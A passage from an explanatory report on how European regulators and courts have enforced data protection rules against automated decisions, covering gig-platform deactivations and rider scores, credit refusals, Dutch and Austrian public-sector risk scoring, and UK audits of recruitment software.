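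The failure to inform drivers may also have affected many who kept their accounts. About 120,000 people drove for Uber in Europe at the time of the breaches behind the first fine, according to the Dutch authority's press release, *Uber fined €10 million for infringement of privacy regulations*. Dividing by 120,000 gives €6,875 per driver, but that figure is not sound either, because software probably never blocked most of them. The authority has not published the number of drivers affected. A GDPR fine is a penalty rather than compensation, and regulators calculate it starting from the company's turnover and the seriousness of the breach. The number of victims is one factor in that seriousness, so a court could still consider Uber's point on appeal.

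### What Italian inspectors saw inside a rider score

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, inspected two delivery companies in 2019 without waiting for a complaint. It sent inspectors to Deliveroo's Italian office on 19 and 20 June and, four weeks later, to Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the Spanish company Glovo.

At Foodinho the inspectors had direct access to the company's systems. They watched riders' positions on a live map and opened the spreadsheet that held the riders' scores. *Ordinanza ingiunzione nei confronti di Foodinho s.r.l* (Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, 2021) explains that riders booked hourly slots in advance and that those with higher scores could see the calendar earlier. Foodinho left some slots for everyone, but riders with low scores saw a calendar with fewer slots left, so they had less choice of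 hours even though they may never have seen a refusal.

Inspectors returned for a second case in 2023 and recorded a different formula, which varied by city. The table compares the weights from the first inspection with those for Florence.

| Component of the score | Italy, 2019 | Florence, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Orders delivered | 10% | 45% |
| Customer ratings | 15% | 33% |
| Work in busy hours | 35% | 17% |
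| Platform productivity | 35% | Not used |
| Ratings from restaurants and shops | 5% | Not used |
| Missed shifts | Not listed separately | 5% |

The newer formula also compared riders with one another. If the lowest result in a city was 4 and the highest was 5, the software rescaled the results to run from 0 to 5, so a rider with 4.2 would get 1.0. Someone always comes last under this method, even if every rider in the city does good work, and a rider who sees only the final score would have trouble working this out.

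The inspections show that a regulator can learn a lot about scoring software in a few days on site. But the weights came from the company's statements, and the company also wrote the algorithm descriptions it handed over in 2019. The counts and maps from the live system are stronger evidence, though they can also mislead.

In 2019 the inspectors recorded that Foodinho kept the exact route of each delivery for about ten months, and after that only the start and end points. In December 2022, however, the platform still showed exact routes from October 2018, a little over nine months before the first inspection. The most likely explanation is that the software only started recording routes in October 2018, and the inspectors mistook the age of the feature for a deletion rule. They had read the screen correctly, but to find the error they would have needed to check the deletion settings or look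 again a few months later.

Italy's data protection authority fined Foodinho €2.6 million in June 2021 and Deliveroo €2.5 million the following month. It also ordered Foodinho to change how it handled riders' data and to check that its booking and assignment algorithms did not discriminate, according to Wikilabour's *Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, Ordinanza ingiunzione 10 giugno 2021* (2021). The order therefore left Foodinho to test its own software.

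### Back at Foodinho

The second case began after Sebastian Galassi, a rider, had a fatal road accident in Florence on 1 October 2022 while making a delivery. Newspapers reported that the company had disconnected his account. The authority opened an investigation on its own initiative. A specialised unit of Italy's financial police carried out the first inspections in December 2022 and early 2023, and another followed in July 2023 after a tip about the riders' app.

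Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024) records Foodinho's explanation that an employee had deactivated Galassi's account by hand so that nobody else could use it, and that the system then sent him its standard message by mistake. According to Foodinho, the employee had to choose a reason from a list that did not include death, and picked "other". If this is right, the event that triggered the investigation was not an automated decision.

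During the inspection, though, the inspectors found decisions on a much larger scale. An analyst at the company searched the system and counted 6,369 deactivated accounts and 53,861 blocked ones in 2022. Foodinho had 36,545 active riders that year, so either the system blocked many riders repeatedly or a large share of the blocked accounts belonged to people who had stopped working.

The company blocked riders under fixed rules, for instance when a rider held too much cash from customers or let a document expire. It sent the first notice automatically, and an employee checked the rider's documents only later, before lifting the block. When the company suspected fraud, it suspended the account and gave the rider six days to respond. Staff read any reply, and if none came, the rider received a termination letter.

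The Italian authority fined Foodinho €5 million. GDPR Enforcement Tracker's *Foodinho Srl* lists 14 provisions, including Article 22(3), which sets out the safeguards for permitted automated decisions. The authority faulted Foodinho for missing safeguards, whereas the Dutch authority found that Uber had broken the prohibition itself.

The Foodinho case covered more than 35,000 riders, and until August 2023 the app tracked their location even when they had closed it, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The Privacy Supervisor sanctions Foodinho for personal data breaches*.

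The repeat case is the best available evidence on whether a platform complies after a decision against it, and it shows mixed compliance at best. In 2019, inspectors found that staff could view riders in every country where Glovo operated. In December 2022, the live map still covered every city in the world where Glovo operated. The 2021 decision required checks for discrimination, yet customer ratings, which can reflect customers' prejudices, had more than twice as much weight in Florence in 2023 as in 2019. Eurofound's *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches* (2024) reports that the authority then ordered measures against discriminatory uses of customer feedback.

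Foodinho did change some practices. It dropped ratings from restaurants and shops, and it said that passing an order to another rider did not affect a rider's score. In July 2022, it had also stopped using facial recognition to check riders' identities. The authority's first decision may have contributed to these changes, but so may other legal pressure.

Enforcement is difficult partly because the company under investigation may not control the software. Foodinho told inspectors in 2019 that it could set local parameters but could not modify the algorithm that assigned orders, which its parent company developed in Spain. In the second case, "Bad rating" and "Many reassignments" still appeared in the system as possible reasons for a block. Foodinho said it used neither in Italy and had asked its parent to switch them off. An order against such a subsidiary works only if the parent changes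 a product it supplies to the whole group. The authority also has to return to check whether the change was made, and in this case it returned because of a newspaper story.

### Drivers who went to court themselves

Some drivers sued Uber and Ola in Amsterdam in 2020 instead of relying on a data protection authority. Worker Info Exchange, a group that helps platform workers obtain and use their data, supported them. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled largely in the drivers' favour.

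In the Uber deactivation case, the company argued that its staff had reviewed the fraud flags, but the court found that these reviews were only symbolic, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). The court also held that Uber could not use trade secrets to withhold information relevant to explaining the decisions. In the Ola case, the court ordered the company to explain how it used drivers' earnings profiles and "fraud probability scores" in automated decisions.

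The Uber ruling deals more directly than the later fine with whether human involvement was meaningful. Uber pointed to human reviewers but still lost on this point against three of the four drivers. Uber had the burden of proof, so the court did not have to inspect its systems.

But the court could only help the drivers who had sued, and even they had to go back to it. In October 2023 it found that Uber had not complied and ordered the company to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay. At that daily rate, €584,000 is equivalent to 146 days of delay.

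The lawsuits may also have helped the authority. Its 2024 decision on data transfers describes how low ratings led to exclusion, and the footnotes to that passage cite numbered paragraphs of what appears to be a court judgment, though the authority blacked out the name. The passage is only background to the decision, so it does not show that the authority relied on a court for its findings on deactivation two years later.

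### Who notices the breach

None of these cases started with an authority spotting a suspicious pattern in data it already held. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme collected the French drivers' complaints. Sterling reports that PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group, had helped those drivers request data about the decisions affecting their work. Worker Info Exchange brought the Amsterdam cases. The first Italian inspections come closest to an exception because the authority chose the companies itself, but it learned of the Galassi case from the press.

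Such groups can compare messages from many drivers, which one driver can hardly do alone. A blocked driver knows that the work has stopped but not whether a person or a program stopped it. If fifty drivers find that their messages have the same wording and were sent within seconds of a flag, automation is a much better explanation than a series of individual judgments. Many people may not even know that they can object. Nearly two in five Dutch residents were unaware of their right to human intervention, according to PPC Land's report on research that the Dutch authority published in April 2026.

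Some groups also do technical work. Campaigners analysed the network traffic of Glovo's app and found that it shared riders' movements with undisclosed third parties. The Italian authority confirmed this, according to EDRi's *Italian DPA’s €5M fine against Glovo marks milestone for workers’ rights*. EDRi urged unions and activists to send the decision to authorities in other countries, because Glovo gives the same app to its subsidiaries there. Those authorities have no duty to follow it up. Traffic analysis can show what data leaves a rider's phone, but not how a company's servers calculate a score or whether anyone reviews the result.

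Pay decisions are even harder to check because a driver sees the fare offered for a ride but not what the software would have offered someone else. Stichting WIE International, a Dutch foundation, has brought a class action claiming that Uber breaches Article 22 when its software sets drivers' pay and allocates rides. The Dutch fine covered neither practice. According to the foundation's summary of the claim, *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, economists at the consultancy Oxera analysed data that the foundation had obtained through access requests. They estimated that 48% of the drivers in a Dutch dataset were earning less per hour than before, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. In a British dataset, the share was 66.7% and the average loss £5,337.

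The foundation commissioned these preliminary estimates for its own lawsuit, and drivers who ask for their data may be the ones who already suspect that they are losing money. No court has ruled on the claim. If the foundation is right, automated pay affected far more drivers than automated blocks did, but the authority's six-year investigation ended with a decision that covered only the blocks, the part that drivers could see for themselves.

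### How long the cases took

| Case | Start | Decision | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, information | Complaint, June 2020 | December 2023 | 3 years 6 months |
| Uber, data transfers | Added complaint, September 2020 | July 2024 | 3 years 10 months |
| Uber, deactivations | Complaint, June 2020 | August 2026 | 6 years 2 months |
| Deliveroo | Inspection, June 2019 | July 2021 | 2 years 1 month |
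| Foodinho, first case | Inspection, July 2019 | June 2021 | 1 year 11 months |
| Foodinho, second case | Inspection, December 2022 | November 2024 | 1 year 11 months |
| Uber and Ola in court | Lawsuits, 2020 | April 2023 | Under 3 years |

The Italian cases took about a third as long as the Uber deactivation case. The comparison somewhat overstates the Italian authority's speed, because it times the Italian cases from an inspection and leaves out the period before it. Foodinho had been active in Italy since 2016. The Italian authority could also act against a local subsidiary that accepted responsibility for its riders' data, whereas the Dutch authority had to agree its decision with counterparts in other countries. If the Ligue des droits de l'Homme raised the deactivations only in its 2021 additions, the Dutch case took closer to five years than six.

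The Amsterdam lawsuits are a fairer comparison, since they began in the same year, against the same company and over similar deactivations. The appeal court found against Uber more than three years before the authority did, so it was clearly faster for a driver who wanted an explanation. However, the court had less to establish, because it ruled on a few named drivers rather than on practices across Europe over several years, and it did not have to justify a fine of hundreds of millions.

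The fine came almost four years after the conduct it punished. The drivers received no money from it, and PersonalData.io is preparing a separate class action to seek compensation. Uber had already stopped the practices in or before 2022, after the Dutch authority had begun to investigate and while the drivers' lawsuits were under way. The investigation or the lawsuits may have prompted the change, or Uber may have made it for business reasons.

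Later cases will partly fall under the EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had until 2 December 2026 to write into national law. Kaamel notes that the directive requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. Platforms will no longer be able to defend an automatic block as necessary for the contract. If a company names an employee who approved a block, an authority will still need the kind of evidence that the Amsterdam court demanded from Uber.

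## Decisions on credit scoring and on public authorities

Customers who were refused credit started most of the cases against lenders described below, while outsiders such as journalists and campaign groups exposed most of the problems in government. This may be because people learn about some decisions sooner than others. Drivers notice a blocked account within hours, and someone refused a credit card gets a message, though often without a useful reason. But if a government program marks a parent's benefit claim as a fraud risk, the parent may hear nothing until an official demands documents months later.

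| Case | Who acted first | Main legal grounds | Main evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin bank | Refused customer | Duty to explain | Application process and the bank's replies | €300,000 fine |
| Hamburg financial company | Refused customers | Duties to inform and explain | The company's replies | €492,000 fine, clearer explanations |
| KSV1870, Austria | Refused customer | Article 22, duties to inform and explain | Both companies' statements, timing of two emails | Ban covering one person's data |
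| Budapest Bank, Hungary | Authority | Legal basis, transparency, right to object | The bank's own documents | Fine of over €650,000 |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Ombudsman, journalists, members of parliament | Legal basis, fairness | Tax authority's records | €2.75 million fine |
| Dutch fraud list | Journalists | Legal basis, accuracy, security | Tax authority's records | €3.7 million fine |
| SyRI, Netherlands | Campaign groups | Right to private life | The legislation, since the state withheld the risk model | Court ruled against the scheme |
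| Austrian jobseeker scoring | Authority, after public criticism | Statutory basis, Article 22 | The agency's rules and documents | Ban, annulled five years later |

### Credit cards refused without a reason

In Berlin, a man with a high regular income and a good credit score applied for a credit card through a bank's online form. The bank's algorithm rejected him based on his answers and data from outside sources. He asked why, the bank refused to give a comprehensible answer, and he complained to the city's data protection authority (BlnBDI). The authority fined the bank €300,000, according to the press release on its annual report, *Berliner Beauftragte für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit veröffentlicht Jahresbericht 2023* (2024). Enforcement Tracker identifies the bank as Deutsche Kreditbank and dates the fine to 31 May 2023.

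The Berlin authority based the fine on the general duty of transparency, the right to an explanation and the safeguards in Article 22(3). It did not fine the bank for automating the refusal. When setting the amount, it considered the bank's high turnover and that the bank had deliberately designed its application and information process this way. Moldova's data protection authority (NCPDP) summarised the case in *German Federal Data Protection Authority imposes 300 000 euro fine against bank*, although Berlin's authority is a state body.

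The Hamburg case was very similar. When rejected applicants asked for reasons, the company's answers were too general to be useful. According to the Hamburg authority's annual report, HmbBfDI's *34. Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz* (2026), complaints led to the case, and the authority based the fine on the duties to inform and explain.

During the proceedings, the company and the authority worked out new wording for refusals that applicants could understand and that still protected the company's legitimate secrets. The authority lowered the fine considerably because the company had cooperated, as HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025) also notes. The company accepted the reduced fine.

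The Hamburg fine changed how a lender behaves. Future applicants should get better explanations, which they can use to correct an error or contest a refusal. But the duties to inform do not require the lender to use better criteria, and a clear explanation can be wrong. To check whether the agreed wording matches what the software does, the authority would have to run test applications through the software or compare past refusals with the reasons given.

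Both cases also depended on applicants who had reason to doubt the refusal. A man with a good income and a good score knows that a refusal is odd, but someone with two old debts would probably think he deserved it, even if the software had confused him with another person. Complaints are therefore more likely to reveal errors about creditworthy people, who may not be the people errors hurt most.

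### An energy contract that lasted one minute

On 17 October 2023, a service that arranges energy contracts applied to the Austrian supplier Unsere Wasserkraft on a customer's behalf. The supplier sent him a welcome email and then, within a minute, another refusing him because of his credit rating. Between the two emails, its system had queried KSV1870, an Austrian credit agency whose software predicts payment problems. The customer said his score was 403, where a higher number means a higher risk. The supplier later indicated in a letter that it automatically refused anyone with a score of 400 or more.

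noyb filed a complaint for him in August 2024, and the Austrian data protection authority upheld most of it about a year later. As Datenschutzbehörde (2025) explains in the decision, the supplier had admitted that no human took part. The authority added that nobody could check documents, query a database, decide and write a message within a minute. It relied on the parties' matching accounts and did not need to examine the scoring model.

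KSV1870 argued that it only provided information and that the supplier made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice had rejected this argument in the SCHUFA case, and the authority followed that judgment. The refusal came seven weeks before the judgment, but the authority held that the judgment still applied, because the Court interprets the law as it has stood all along.

The authority then allowed the supplier to automate its refusals because the supplier needed to check creditworthiness before entering into a contract. KSV1870 could not use this exception, since it had no contract with the customer and neither side had ever planned one. The customer had not consented, and no statute authorised the scoring, so KSV1870 had breached Article 22. Both companies had also failed to inform him properly.

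The decision includes a rare calculation of whether automation is "necessary". The supplier received 6,000 to 10,000 applications a month. The authority took the lower figure and assumed 30 minutes for each manual check, which comes to 3,000 hours a month, or the work of about 18 full-time employees. It considered manual checking on that scale economically unreasonable.

This calculation assumes that a person would have to check every application. Applicants don't need protection from being accepted, so the supplier could automate approvals and have staff check only the refusals. If the software refused one applicant in ten, staff would have 600 files to check, which would take 300 hours and require fewer than two employees. The 10% is only an illustration, but the supplier could have told the authority the real figure. The supplier did give the number of applications, and the authority found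 its statement credible.

After this customer complained to KSV1870, the agency checked his score by hand and improved it. The supplier had already offered him a less favourable tariff than the one he had applied for, in January 2024, but by then he had signed a more expensive contract elsewhere.

The authority ordered both companies to explain the score to him within four weeks, including how much each piece of data counted. It also banned KSV1870 from calculating scores about him for automated decisions without his consent. The same reasoning would apply to anyone the agency scores in this way, but the ban covers only his data, and others might each have to complain separately. The decision was not final when noyb (2025) reported it, and noyb expected the companies to appeal.

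An authority can reach a whole trade more quickly by giving advice. In March 2025, six months before this decision, the Datenschutzbehörde sent the trade body for Austria's credit agencies a circular about explaining credit scores. noyb has also coordinated access requests by 2,440 people to CRIF, another credit agency, and found more than 28,000 transmitted scores, according to datenschutz notizen. An authority could use such data as a starting point for ordering changes for everyone.

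Thirteen months is fairly quick for a contested case. A person who complained about another Austrian credit agency in December 2018 did not win a partial victory in court until May 2025, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*.

### Why authorities use other articles

Hungary's fine against Budapest Bank shows that an authority can penalise emotion detection without relying on Article 22. The bank's software searched recordings of customers' calls for keywords and signs of emotion, then ranked the callers so that employees could decide which dissatisfied customers to call back. The authority investigated on its own initiative and fined the bank in February 2022.

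An Article 22 case could have failed because employees chose whom to call, so the software did not make the decision alone, and because a missed callback seems much less serious than a refused loan. The authority could instead show that the bank had not told customers about the emotion analysis and had given them no real chance to object. The bank had relied on its "legitimate interests", a legal ground that requires an organisation to weigh its interests against those of the people concerned, but it had not done so properly. Its risk assessment had described the processing as high-risk. The authority could find much of this in the bank's paperwork, and none of it depended on how accurately the software recognised anger.

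An authority that relies on Article 22 of the GDPR must prove that every condition of the rule is met and then address any exception the organisation invokes. For most other breaches, it only has to show that the organisation used personal data. The organisation must then show that it had a legal ground and treated people fairly, because the GDPR makes it accountable for both. The maximum fine is the same either way.

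Some cases require even less technical understanding, since an investigator can check whether a register has an entry without understanding the model behind it. The EDPB reports that Poland's authority fined Toyota Bank Polska a total of €132,000. Of this, €72,000 was for leaving credit-score profiling out of the bank's register of data processing and failing to assess the risks of the profiling. The rest concerned a separate provision. LfD Niedersachsen's *Bußgelder in Höhe von 705.000 Euro nach DSGVO in Niedersachsen* (2026), a list of fines from the German state of Lower Saxony, includes cases against lenders that profiled customers for advertising without a legal basis.

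What an authority can order depends on the provision it chooses. After a transparency case, the refused applicant gets an explanation but may still not get the card. If the organisation had no legal basis, the authority can stop the whole system, including the parts where a human approves the decision. Legal basis therefore often gives an authority more power than Article 22, and authorities that use it are not necessarily avoiding difficult systems.

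But each time an authority wins on other grounds, it leaves unsettled how much a human reviewer must do for a decision not to count as automated. Companies get no guidance on this question and the authority gains no experience in investigating it, even though it will come up constantly when AI drafts recommendations for employees to approve.

Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), a ruling by Austria's highest administrative court, confirms that a person can demand an explanation of the logic behind a decision only if it was an automated decision under Article 22. The Berlin and Hamburg cases met this condition because the software had plainly decided alone. If an employee had approved each refusal, the authorities would have had to examine that employee's role before they could enforce this right to an explanation.

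### Dutch families and the fraud list

For years, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and made many of them repay everything they had received. The National Ombudsman criticised its methods in 2017. Journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws, and a few persistent members of parliament, uncovered much of the rest. A parliamentary inquiry published its findings in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

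The Dutch data protection authority published its investigation of the tax authority in July 2020 and imposed a €2.75 million fine in December 2021. It found that the tax authority had kept records of Dutch applicants' second nationality without needing them. These records still covered about 1.4 million people in May 2018. Officials had also used nationality to search for organised fraud, and it was one of the indicators in a system that selected risky applications.

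Staff examined the applications that the system selected, so the tax authority could have argued that software did not make the final decision. The data protection authority did not have to settle this point. It concluded that using nationality in this way had no lawful ground and was discriminatory. For this, its investigators had to establish that nationality was an input, but not how much it changed each family's score.

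The second case concerned the Fraude Signalering Voorziening, a list on which the tax authority recorded signs of possible fraud. More than 270,000 people were on it, many without knowing. Some had done nothing wrong but could not get a payment plan for their debts because they were on the list. The tax authority shut the list down in February 2020, while journalists were reporting on it. The fine of €3.7 million followed in April 2022.

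This fine covered six breaches. The largest part, €1 million, was for having no legal basis, and others were for unclear purposes, inaccurate entries, keeping data too long and poor security. The last €450,000 was because the tax authority waited more than a year to ask its own data protection officer about a risk assessment. Insisting on this simple paperwork might have exposed the list much earlier.

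In both cases the data protection authority confirmed and punished a problem that others had already made public. Its findings still mattered because they established what the tax authority had done and that it was unlawful. But they are weak evidence that the data protection authority can detect such problems, since it had the power to enter the tax offices and demand files throughout the years when parents were losing their homes and savings. The fines moved money from one part of the Dutch state to another, and they did little to change behaviour because the tax authority had already abandoned the practices.

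### A secret risk model in court

SyRI was a Dutch government system that combined data from several agencies, on subjects such as work, taxes, benefits and debts, to flag people for fraud investigations. The government used it in specific, mostly poor neighbourhoods and did not tell residents individually that it was analysing their data. It went ahead with the system even though the Council of State, which advises on Dutch legislation, and the data protection authority's predecessor had both raised concerns about the draft rules in 2014.

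Civil rights groups, a trade union federation and two writers sued. On 5 February 2020 the district court in The Hague held that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The state had refused to disclose the risk model, arguing that people could use the information to evade detection. The court therefore could not check how the model worked or whether it discriminated, and this lack of transparency was a main reason it rejected the legislation.

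The court left open whether a SyRI report was an automated decision under Article 22. It found that being flagged had a significant effect on a person's private life. It used GDPR principles such as transparency to interpret the Convention. The government did not appeal, and SyRI ended.

A data protection authority could have demanded the model and examined it. The court decided the case without doing so, because the state had to justify its interference with people's privacy and could not do that with a secret model. A rule that requires the owner to justify a system can be more useful than technical staff for stopping one that the owner will not explain. The rule does not help when the owner discloses everything and somebody has to work out whether the model is fair.

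A similar dispute is under way in France over the family benefits agency, CNAF, which scores recipients to select households for checks. The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net obtained the source code of older versions of the system and found that low income and unemployment raised a household's score. In October 2024, it and 14 other organisations challenged the system before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, where the case continued through 2025. Here too, outsiders examined the technology themselves and went to a court rather than the data protection authority.

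### Fining the government

Dutch law allowed the data protection authority to fine the tax authority. German federal law bars fines on public authorities, except where they compete in the market like companies, and Austrian law also protects public bodies from fines. France's authority cannot fine the state. Ireland caps fines on public bodies at €1 million, so the €550,000 fine on the Department of Social Protection over facial matching was more than half the maximum, though far smaller than the fines on technology companies. Poland's cap is 100,000 złoty (roughly €23,000).

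These limits affect the statistics on fines. The Berlin authority imposed €549,410 in fines in 2023, all on private organisations, according to BlnBDI. In the same year, it found that Berlin's police were keeping about 7.5 million case records past their deletion date for parliamentary inquiries and could not justify their selection of records, a breach for which a private company could have been fined. Commissioner Meike Kamp responded that the police must be able to explain why they do not delete particular data.

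Individual officials have less protection from fines than public bodies do. Hamburg's data protection authority, HmbBfDI, reported that by September 2025 it had fined six employees of the police and other public bodies that year for looking people up in official databases without a work reason. It cannot, however, fine the police force itself for scoring people with unlawful software.

There are sensible reasons to limit such fines. Taxpayers pay them, and a benefits agency that loses €5 million may have less to spend on claimants. A minister may care more about a public finding of illegality than about the size of the fine. Regulators often emphasise early advice to public bodies. Berlin's authority worked with the city's IT provider on a standard procedure for digital projects, so that offices would build in data protection from the start and avoid late changes. It is hard to measure whether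 early advice works, because a faulty system that officials abandon at the planning stage leaves few traces.

Data protection authorities also want to keep supervising governments. Hamburg's authority, the HmbBfDI, objects to a German bill that would put a federal agency in charge of supervising AI under the AI Act, including AI used by state administrations. The bill's drafters describe data protection authorities as mainly protecting fundamental rights, and the HmbBfDI answers that it balances data protection against the use of data. It has an obvious interest in the outcome. Its argument also shows a tension in its role, since it advises the city's administration on new systems and may later have to rule against them.

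### The Austrian ban that won by losing

A regulator can order a system stopped even where it cannot impose a fine. In 2016, Austria's public employment service, the AMS, began developing a program to estimate each jobseeker's chance of finding work. According to the judgment in Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), the program used ten kinds of data, including age group, gender, education, health problems and care duties, but not motivation, addiction, debts or housing. It then sorted people into groups with high, medium or low chances.

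The AMS planned to concentrate support on the middle group. People in the lowest group could still get 90–95% of the support measures but not the expensive specialist training, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*. Advisers would meet each jobseeker and make the final assessment.

The system had drawn public criticism since 2018, partly because being a woman lowered a person's score. The data protection authority opened an investigation in March 2020 without waiting for an individual complaint. In August it banned the system with effect from 1 January 2021, when advisers were due to start using it everywhere, unless the AMS had a proper legal basis by then.

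The authority's main reason was that the employment statute set out the AMS's tasks in general terms but did not authorise this kind of profiling. It also relied on Article 22. It accepted that the AMS's internal guidelines left the final decision to advisers, but said that jobseekers could not enforce these guidelines and that some advisers might simply adopt the score. It worried that shorter consultations would make advisers more likely to do so.

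The courts went back and forth:

- In December 2020, the Federal Administrative Court annulled the ban. It held that Article 22 covers only decisions without any human intervention and that the AMS had left the decision to its advisers.
- In December 2023, two weeks after the SCHUFA judgment, the highest administrative court set that ruling aside. The lower court had to examine the case again, as Eurofound's *Austrian court BVwG rules Public Employment Service AMS algorithm complies with GDPR* explains.
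- In September 2025, the Federal Administrative Court annulled the ban once more and found no breach of Article 22.

In the last ruling, the court examined the advisers' role closely. They had training, always interviewed the jobseeker first and could see why the program had assigned the jobseeker to a group. They had to depart from the score when it was wrong, and the program could not overwrite their corrections. The AMS also planned to monitor how often advisers made changes, so that it could step in if some accepted every score. The court concluded that the advisers' involvement was substantive and saw no sign that they would let the score determine the outcome.

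These are sensible safeguards, and few of the companies in earlier cases had similar ones. But they mostly show what the AMS told advisers to do. The authority had cited expert reports that people tend to follow an algorithm's recommendation, and only data from actual use could show whether advisers with 20 minutes per client would behave differently. The AMS's pilot, which began in late 2018, could have supplied some of that data, and the compulsory system would have supplied far more, but it never started.

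The data protection authority lost the case, but in practice it had stopped the system five years earlier. Johannes Kopf, the head of the AMS, said in VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* that the AMS deleted everything connected with the program in autumn 2020 and lost almost all of an investment of about €2.5 million. He complained of public prejudgment and said the AMS would not revive the program.

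The case is good evidence that an order can work faster and more completely than a fine, but this one succeeded partly because the authority acted before the national launch, when few people relied on the system. The AMS is also a public body that obeyed at once, whereas a company making money from such software would have had more reason to preserve it during the appeal. If the last court was right, the order ended a lawful system, and the AMS got no remedy that could restore it. Kopf remarked that anyone building such a tool today would probably use AI instead of the old regression calculations, which an outsider could at least check line by line.

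## Audits that regulators began without a complaint

Most of the cases so far began because someone outside the authority noticed a problem. To find breaches that outsiders can't see, an authority has to choose organisations itself and examine how they use their software. Hungary's bank case and the first Italian platform inspections started that way, but each concerned only one or two companies. Larger programmes exist, but few of them examine the software's inner workings.

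### How an audit works

A regulator auditing banks that use software to refuse loans first has to decide which banks to examine. A random sample would show how common breaches are, while a sample of banks with unusual refusal rates would probably reveal more serious ones.

The auditor then asks for documents, such as the model's design, its list of inputs, the bank's own accuracy tests and the instructions to clerks. These mostly describe what the bank intended. Access to the live system can show what happens in practice, such as that clerks open each file for four seconds, or that the model uses postcodes even though the design document doesn't mention them.

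The auditor can then test the model's outputs by submitting pairs of invented applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and checking whether the score changes. This shows whether the model responds to sex, but not how many real applicants were refused a loan because of it. Past applications can show how many men and women were refused, but not always why, because the two groups may also differ in income or repayment history.

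The auditor then ties each finding to a legal duty, sets a deadline and returns to check. On that visit the auditor should repeat the original test, because the bank's written assurance that it has fixed the model is weak evidence.

### Britain's audits of recruitment software

Between August 2023 and May 2024, Britain's data protection authority, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), audited companies that make AI tools for recruitment. Some tools searched databases for suitable candidates, and others scored CVs or assessed people through games and interview answers. The ICO excluded generative AI and emotion detection in video interviews from the audits.

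The companies agreed to be audited, although British law also lets the ICO compel an audit. The ICO (2024) gave the number of companies only as "several" when it announced the results, so nobody can work out how many problems it found per company.

According to the ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024), the auditors read policies, interviewed privacy and technical staff, and studied design documents and system specifications. The published method does not include running the tools on test candidates.

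The auditors still found several problems. Some search tools let recruiters filter out candidates by characteristics that discrimination law protects. One company said it kept profiles for a year but restarted that period whenever a profile changed, so it kept most of its database indefinitely. Another company's privacy policy referred candidates to the recruiters' policies, which referred them back to the company's. A third company had reasoned that its tool was "at least better than random" and launched it without a planned accuracy test.

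Bias is harder to check from documents. Many providers tested for it with the "four fifths rule", which requires each group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. But several did not know their candidates' sex or ethnicity and guessed it, often from their names.

Wrong guesses about who is male or female can make a failing tool pass. Suppose a tool selects 50% of men and 38% of women. The ratio is 76%, below the 80% threshold, so the tool fails. Now suppose there are equal numbers of men and women, and the provider mislabels one in ten men as female and one in ten women as male. The selection rate becomes 48.8% for the group labelled male and 39.2% for the group labelled female. The ratio is now just over 80%, so the tool passes even though it selects exactly the same people.

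The ICO concluded that guessed characteristics were not accurate enough for monitoring bias. It could therefore tell providers that their tests were unreliable, but somebody would have to rerun the tests with accurate data to learn whether a tool discriminated.

The ICO made 296 recommendations. The companies accepted 97% of them in full and the remaining 3% (about nine) in part. It is less clear how many they carried out. The ICO's announcement says that it followed up and confirmed that the companies had implemented the recommended actions. The report says only that the ICO went back to certain organisations with significant outstanding risks and confirmed that they had "undertaken work towards implementing" its recommendations. One audited company, quoted in the announcement, said it was still working on them.

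The companies also rated the audits 9.7 out of 10 for improving their understanding of the privacy risks in their tools. The score is not surprising, because they had received free expert advice and no fine. A company that expected bad results could also have declined to take part.

### What employers did with the tools

The providers had designed the audited tools to support human recruiters rather than replace them. Article 22 would not apply if recruiters used them that way. From March 2025 to January 2026, however, the ICO spoke to more than 30 employers that used automation in hiring, and in March 2026 it concluded in *Recruitment rewired* that many were probably making solely automated decisions. DLA Piper's *UK ICO report on automated decision-making in recruitment* (2026) points out that most of these employers had thought their tools only supported decisions.

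Both findings can be right. Suppose a provider sells a tool that scores job applicants, with a note that a recruiter should always make the decision. An employer with 5,000 applicants for 20 jobs has its recruiters read the 200 applications with the highest scores. Nobody reads the other 4,800, so software alone has rejected them. An auditor at the provider would see the note, but only an auditor at the employer would see that most applications went unread.

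Under this arrangement, people also give their attention to the candidates who need it least. If employers include meaningful human involvement, the ICO now expects them to apply it consistently to everyone within a hiring stage.

The ICO describes this work as voluntary engagement, "not an audit or investigation". It wrote to employers that were probably making automated decisions and set them a deadline to improve. The ICO's *Next steps* reports that 16 had already agreed to act on its recommendations. *Objective 2*, part of the annual report for 2025/26, instead says that the ICO wrote to 16 organisations, which have committed to act. On either account, about half of the employers that took part had probably been making decisions by software alone without enough safeguards. That share can't be applied to all British employers, because the ICO did not choose the participants at random and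 employers with the most to hide had no reason to volunteer.

DLA Piper reads the report as a strong signal that enforcement may follow. The maximum fine is £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ICO (2026) also plans to write a code of practice on AI, as the law requires. In *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026), Arnold & Porter expects the finished code to become the benchmark for good practice. A code would make it easier to say what was wrong with an employer's conduct, but the ICO would still have to find out about that conduct.

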